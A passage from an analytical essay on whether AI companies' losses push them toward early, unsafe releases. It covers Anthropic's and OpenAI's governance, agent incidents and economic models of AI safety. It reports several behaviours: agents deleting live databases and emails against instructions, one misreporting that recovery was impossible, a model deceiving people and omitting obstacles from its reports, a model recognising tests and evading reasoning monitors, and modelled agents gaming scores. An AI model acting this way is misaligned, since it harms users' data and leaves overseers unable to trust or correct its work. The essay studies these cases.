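OpenAI can also make money without autonomous agents. In February 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans, and ads can earn money even when a user only wants a recipe. The companies can also raise prices. Usage limits like Anthropic's effectively do that for heavy users without changing the monthly fee.

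The cost of running AI models falls quickly whether or not companies launch agents early. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a heavy user on a $200 monthly plan costs the company $600 a month, the same work would cost about $46 a month one year later, and the customer would be profitable. Uber couldn't rely on a similar drop in costs because drivers' pay doesn't fall that quickly.

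But customers' demands rarely stay the same. A customer who gives the agent thirteen times as much work, or insists on the newest model, may still cost the company $600. Rivals' costs fall too, which pushes prices down. Falling costs therefore make it easier for a company to stop losing money on a particular plan than to become profitable overall.

### Who can delay a release?

Some of OpenAI's funding has come with conditions, but none of the known conditions required it to launch a product. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI made the change in October. In February 2026 Amazon promised $50 billion, including $35 billion that it would invest only when OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information had reported that the conditions under discussion were a stock-market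 listing or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people.

Under its contract with Cruise, SoftBank paid when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. A condition tied to a public listing is a less direct incentive to launch early, but it still rewards fast growth in the months before the listing. OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

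Anthropic tells investors that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the process. Before each release, a team checks whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Under a separate policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for that policy then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They also need approval from the board and a trust if their case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI makes the danger unavoidable. This extra check is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

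The trust is part of an unusual structure that limits investors' power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three main elements:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.
- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects most of the board.
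- The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

A fund that buys Anthropic's shares therefore can't vote out managers who delay a product. The company's status as a public benefit corporation also matters. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. They would have had more freedom to refuse if Twitter had been a public benefit corporation.

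These protections keep investors from giving orders, but they don't ensure that anyone will choose safety over revenue. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees own shares, so they may dislike a delay, as ordinary investors do. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

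OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit foundation appoints its board. Delaware's attorney general accepted the new structure in 2025 on terms that included giving a safety committee the power to stop a model's release.

Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If a new model would have added 20% to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the delay would cost the company about $3.4 billion in sales, or less than 3% of its cash. It can afford one such delay. Shareholders might react badly to a missed forecast, but that pressure would come from the share price, as at Tesla, rather than from past losses.

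Even with $131 billion, Anthropic might not be able to pay for the worst harm its models could cause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. So Shavell's argument that companies take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they might cause applies more strongly to Anthropic than to a robotaxi company.

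### Three agents that deleted things

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software startup investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a venture-funded company. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

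Programmers had kept test and live data apart for decades, and Replit could have done so before it launched its agent. Replit's is the clearest of the three cases in which the developer left out a safeguard. The company was growing fast on investors' money, which fits the claim about early launches, but nothing Lemkin or Masad wrote connects the missing safeguard to Replit's finances.

The second agent belonged to Amazon, a very profitable company with no investor-subsidized losses to recover. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December, after it decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon blamed the engineer using Kiro, saying that the agent normally requests permission before acting but that the engineer had broader access than expected.

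OpenClaw, a free AI agent that began as one programmer's project, had no such losses either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting her emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

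At Replit, the developer set the level of supervision. Amazon says its engineer's permissions were the problem, and Yue chose to connect OpenClaw to her real inbox. Customers often decide how much supervision an agent gets, which is an important difference from robotaxis, where a passenger can't remove the safety monitor. For example, a programmer can let Claude Code act without asking, through a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously". Customers do this to save time, regardless of how much money the developer has lost.

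The developer still decides whether to offer such a setting and what the agent can access by default. People who are neither developers nor users can also be harmed. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

The harm test is hard to apply to these cases because human programmers also delete live databases, and there is no equivalent of the national crash rate to show how often. Without that baseline, anecdotes can't show that agents are worse than the people they replace. In these cases, though, some developers and customers relied on a plain-language instruction where a technical barrier would have worked.

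Developers also know about more serious failures in their own tests. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security exercises. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and changed the system's settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise they were assigned.

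### One model withheld and another released

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

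This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that losses force AI companies to release whatever they have. OpenAI had lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue the year before, had huge bills coming and was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it still didn't release this model.

However, the decision may have cost OpenAI little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and had a replacement ready in November. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

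OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to its programming agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

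An omission like that weakens supervision. If an agent can't find last month's sales figures and writes the report without saying so, its user has no reason to check it. The instructions help people who use Codex, but a customer who builds a different agent on the same model has to write similar ones.

OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the model's safety document. In some tests, it was better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the other results less reliable. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a model that passes 300 tests without a fault has a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If it behaved well in 200 of them because it recognized them as tests, only the other 100 count, and the upper bound rises to about 3%.

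Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as they get better at concealing their behavior. It also warned that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures, because its success depends on having the best models. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic plans to do. But in them Anthropic identifies competition, rather than past losses, as what could conflict with safety.

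Whether GPT-6.2 Astra was released too early depends on what it is measured against. It was probably no more dangerous than the model it replaced, so the case for delaying it was weaker than the case for delaying GPT-6.1. It would have more difficulty passing the evidence test, at least for work that nobody checks. OpenAI published the model's faults itself, and nothing in its account suggests that it chose the release date for financial reasons.

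### Three economic models of unsafe AI

Three papers from 2026 explain how markets could produce too little safety, or more than one might expect. None covers the case where a developer has past losses to recover.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. They assume that the cost of using agents falls exponentially as computing improves, while the cost of checking falls much less because people have limited time and attention. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing. For tasks in that gap, a company can profit from using agents without checking their work, because other people bear much of the harm.

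Suppose an agent does a job for $1, a person needs $60 worth of time to check it, and an unchecked job has a 20% chance of causing $500 of damage, or $100 on average. For society, the checked job costs $61 and the unchecked one $101, so checking is worthwhile. But if three quarters of the damage falls on others, the unchecked job costs the company only $26, and it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules because making the company pay for all the damage would change its decision.

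They also argue that fewer people will be able to check agents' work well, because agents are taking over the routine tasks that beginners learn from. Having one AI check another is cheap but gives false confidence if both miss the same errors. The argument is persuasive for legal advice or business strategy. It's less so for software and mathematics, where ordinary programs can test some results without a person or an AI.

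Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A business's cost per unit is

c = a + b / nᵝ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety training, and b and β determine how costly errors are and how fast training reduces them. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates its fees with the businesses, which can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers.

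Competition makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. Suppose two businesses sell fairly similar products, with a similarity of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula (1 would mean identical products), and each has a cost of 0.5 per unit and a profit of $40 million. If one cuts its cost to 0.4 through safer AI, its profit rises to about $64 million and its rival's falls to about $35 million. It gains $24 million, but the two together gain only $19 million. If the safety training costs $22 million, the business will pay for it even though this lowers their combined profit.

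The developer may spend too little on safety because its fees don't capture all the benefit this spending brings to the businesses. In the model, minimum safety standards raise the spending, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

The result about competition is encouraging but narrow. It applies to everyday errors that lose a business money or damage its reputation, such as bad advice to a customer, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The main model also has only one developer, so it doesn't cover a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition between developers could still make AI less safe, even if competition between businesses that use it, such as travel agencies, makes it safer.

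In Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the agents themselves misbehave. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that an agent cares about its owner's profit but also about a score that the owner doesn't value, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. It diverts an amount b of its computing power to the score, up to the point where

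m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here ψ and b₀ describe how attractive the score is, and m is the share of profit the owner can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster.

Suppose ψ is 10, b₀ is 1 and m is 1. If another unit of useful work brings in a profit of 2, the agent diverts 4 units of computing power. If agents everywhere do this, businesses have less useful AI and want fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall and useful AI work becomes more profitable. If the profit rises to 2.5, the agent diverts only 3 units, so the change in prices reduces diversion even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

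Diversion also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's score. A 20% chance of losing half of everything lowers m to 0.9, and the agent then diverts about 3.4 units. If this effect is strong enough, the economy can settle into either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. These estimates are little more than informed guesses, and they come from the kind of systems the paper is about.

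In Pinter's simplest model economy, investors build too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk it adds for everyone else. When the model has two industries, they can build too little in one of them. Spending more on checking agents doesn't always help, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable. Moving some money from new capacity to checking can help.

One extension of the model includes an earlier loss, but that loss is damage from a disaster rather than money spent on cheap sales. After the disaster, people save less and build less AI. Useful AI work becomes more valuable, and agents divert less of their capacity.
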